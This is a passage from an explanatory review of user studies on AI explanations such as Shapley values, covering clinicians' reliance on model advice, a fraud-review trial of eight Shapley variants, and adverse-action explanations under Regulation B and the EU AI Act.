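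The physicians did not distinguish well between good and bad advice. They adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions, but the lung cancer experts also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones, and the non-experts 63.6%. Experts and non-experts agreed with each other much more after using the tool, as one would expect if both groups were following the same advice.

The physicians also estimated how long each patient would survive, choosing from five ranges. The share of correct answers rose from 16.5% to 22.5%. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

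### Insulin doses: higher confidence, uncertain accuracy

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did include a prediction-only step. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the dose recommended by a neural network, and finally with the dose and an explanation. At least a week passed between steps. The researchers measured errors against doses chosen by three specialists:

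| What the clinicians saw | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Records and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Records, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Each step reduced the error by about the same amount. Neither reduction was statistically significant alone, but the combined reduction was, so it is unclear from the study whether the explanation improved accuracy. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same cases three times. Junior clinicians improved significantly over the three steps and senior ones did not, but confidence rose in both groups.

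He and his colleagues produced the explanations with a Shapley method that, unlike ordinary SHAP, also scores pairs of features, and they added penalties for scores that contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood glucose had risen after a cut in his insulin, and the explanation without penalties counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose. With the penalties, the combination counted toward a higher dose. The penalties also raised the share of items that specialists judged completely correct from 52.5% to 74.3%.

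This made the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful, because the penalties changed the explanations but not the neural network. If the network really was responding to the rise in glucose in the wrong way, the corrected explanation hid a fault that the original had revealed.

For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones made by shuffling the features and their scores. The benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or became negative, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians were therefore responding to the content of the explanations, but faulty ones could still mislead them.

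### Other clinical comparisons

Adding an explanation to a prediction can improve people's decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the model's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). Accuracy here means the average of the rates for correctly identifying melanomas and harmless cases. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's reasoning and did not rank features, so the result does not show that SHAP would have helped.

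Explanations do not always make people follow a model more. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports on 32 physicians who each estimated the chances of survival of 59 patients, then saw a model's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

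The median weight of advice, which measures how far physicians moved towards the model's prediction, was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. A physician who moves from 60% to 67% after the model gives 80% has a weight of 0.35. The measure doesn't show whether physicians were right to move.

Rates of agreement have the same limit, since more agreement is an improvement only when the advice is right. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians' agreement with advice averaged 0.63 when a model showed the contribution of each feature and 0.76 when it showed similar cases. Agreement with a standard scoring rule was 0.42. A review of 57 studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. In three of those 11, some clinicians relied on the system too much or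 used it to confirm what they already believed.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value in one trial

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the most detailed user study comparing Shapley explanations. In their 2026 study, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets covering credit, income, maternal health and real card payments. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software.

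For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was risky, reported their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers kept the layout the same but varied the type of Shapley value, and in the control condition they left out the explanation.

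The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from the control. For clarity, 1 is the average over all the explanations. The deletion score tests the explanations against the model, and lower is better.

| How the method fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
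| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| Any value in a set range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Interventional, whole cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.16 |
| Counterfactual (altered cases with a different outcome) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Cases with a chosen model output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

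None of the eight explanations reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The version with the best result had an odds ratio of 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, that interval means they could be right anywhere from 65% to 80% of the time with one. The study gives no evidence of a benefit, but a moderate benefit is still possible. The explanations did not clearly save time either, and the version that filled in zeros lengthened the median review by 16%.

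Confidence rose most with the conditional and counterfactual versions and with the version that used averages. The increase was close to zero for one version and uncertain for several others, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate the result when they write that explanations consistently increased confidence. Their warning is still justified, because with some versions people became more confident but not measurably more accurate.

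The conditional and counterfactual scores, which raised people's confidence the most, were also the least accurate approximations. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The network's top feature matched that of a much longer Kernel SHAP calculation 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version, compared with 80 to 90% for the other six versions.

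The usual quantitative tests did not predict what people found useful. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score and the lowest rating for clarity. Restricting the background to cases with a chosen output gave the best result on the insertion test and concentrated the scores on the fewest features, but people also found it confusing. In a case-by-case analysis, none of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. People were less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

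The quantitative tests still have a use, because they are meant to check scores against the model. Clarity and confidence are poor measures of success by themselves, since a misleading explanation can seem clear. It is therefore better to test an explanation with its intended users and record whether they decide correctly.

### People who receive the decisions

Most participants in these studies make decisions about other people. A refused loan applicant has less training and a different purpose, such as finding a mistake in her file or deciding what to do next.

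There is less evidence on laypeople. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that people without medical training judged radiology reports more accurately when an explanation accompanied the model's prediction. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted explanations from Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, more than those from SHAP. Much of this preference came from the format, because people preferred written explanations to charts. A lender may therefore help applicants more by rewriting the explanation than by changing the method that produces it.

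In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling the applicant that her credit score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and more than four are unlikely to be helpful. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

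A list of top features can satisfy these rules if the lender prepares it carefully. The list should contain only features that counted against the applicant, whereas a ranking by absolute size may also include features that helped her. Using the conditional value function is risky because the list may then include a feature the model never used. The lender should also check that the main reasons stay the same when it recomputes the scores.

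For the applicant with an income of $40,000 and five late payments, such a notice could name income and late payments. That would help her check both entries for errors. She would not learn how much either would have to change for approval, and Regulation B does not require the notice to include that information.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a broader right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

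A list of top features does not explain the system's role. The applicant would also need to know, for example, what score she needed and whether the model's score decided the matter automatically or a loan officer reviewed it. The list could form part of the account of the main elements if the lender states whom it compared her with and puts the features' scores into words she can understand.
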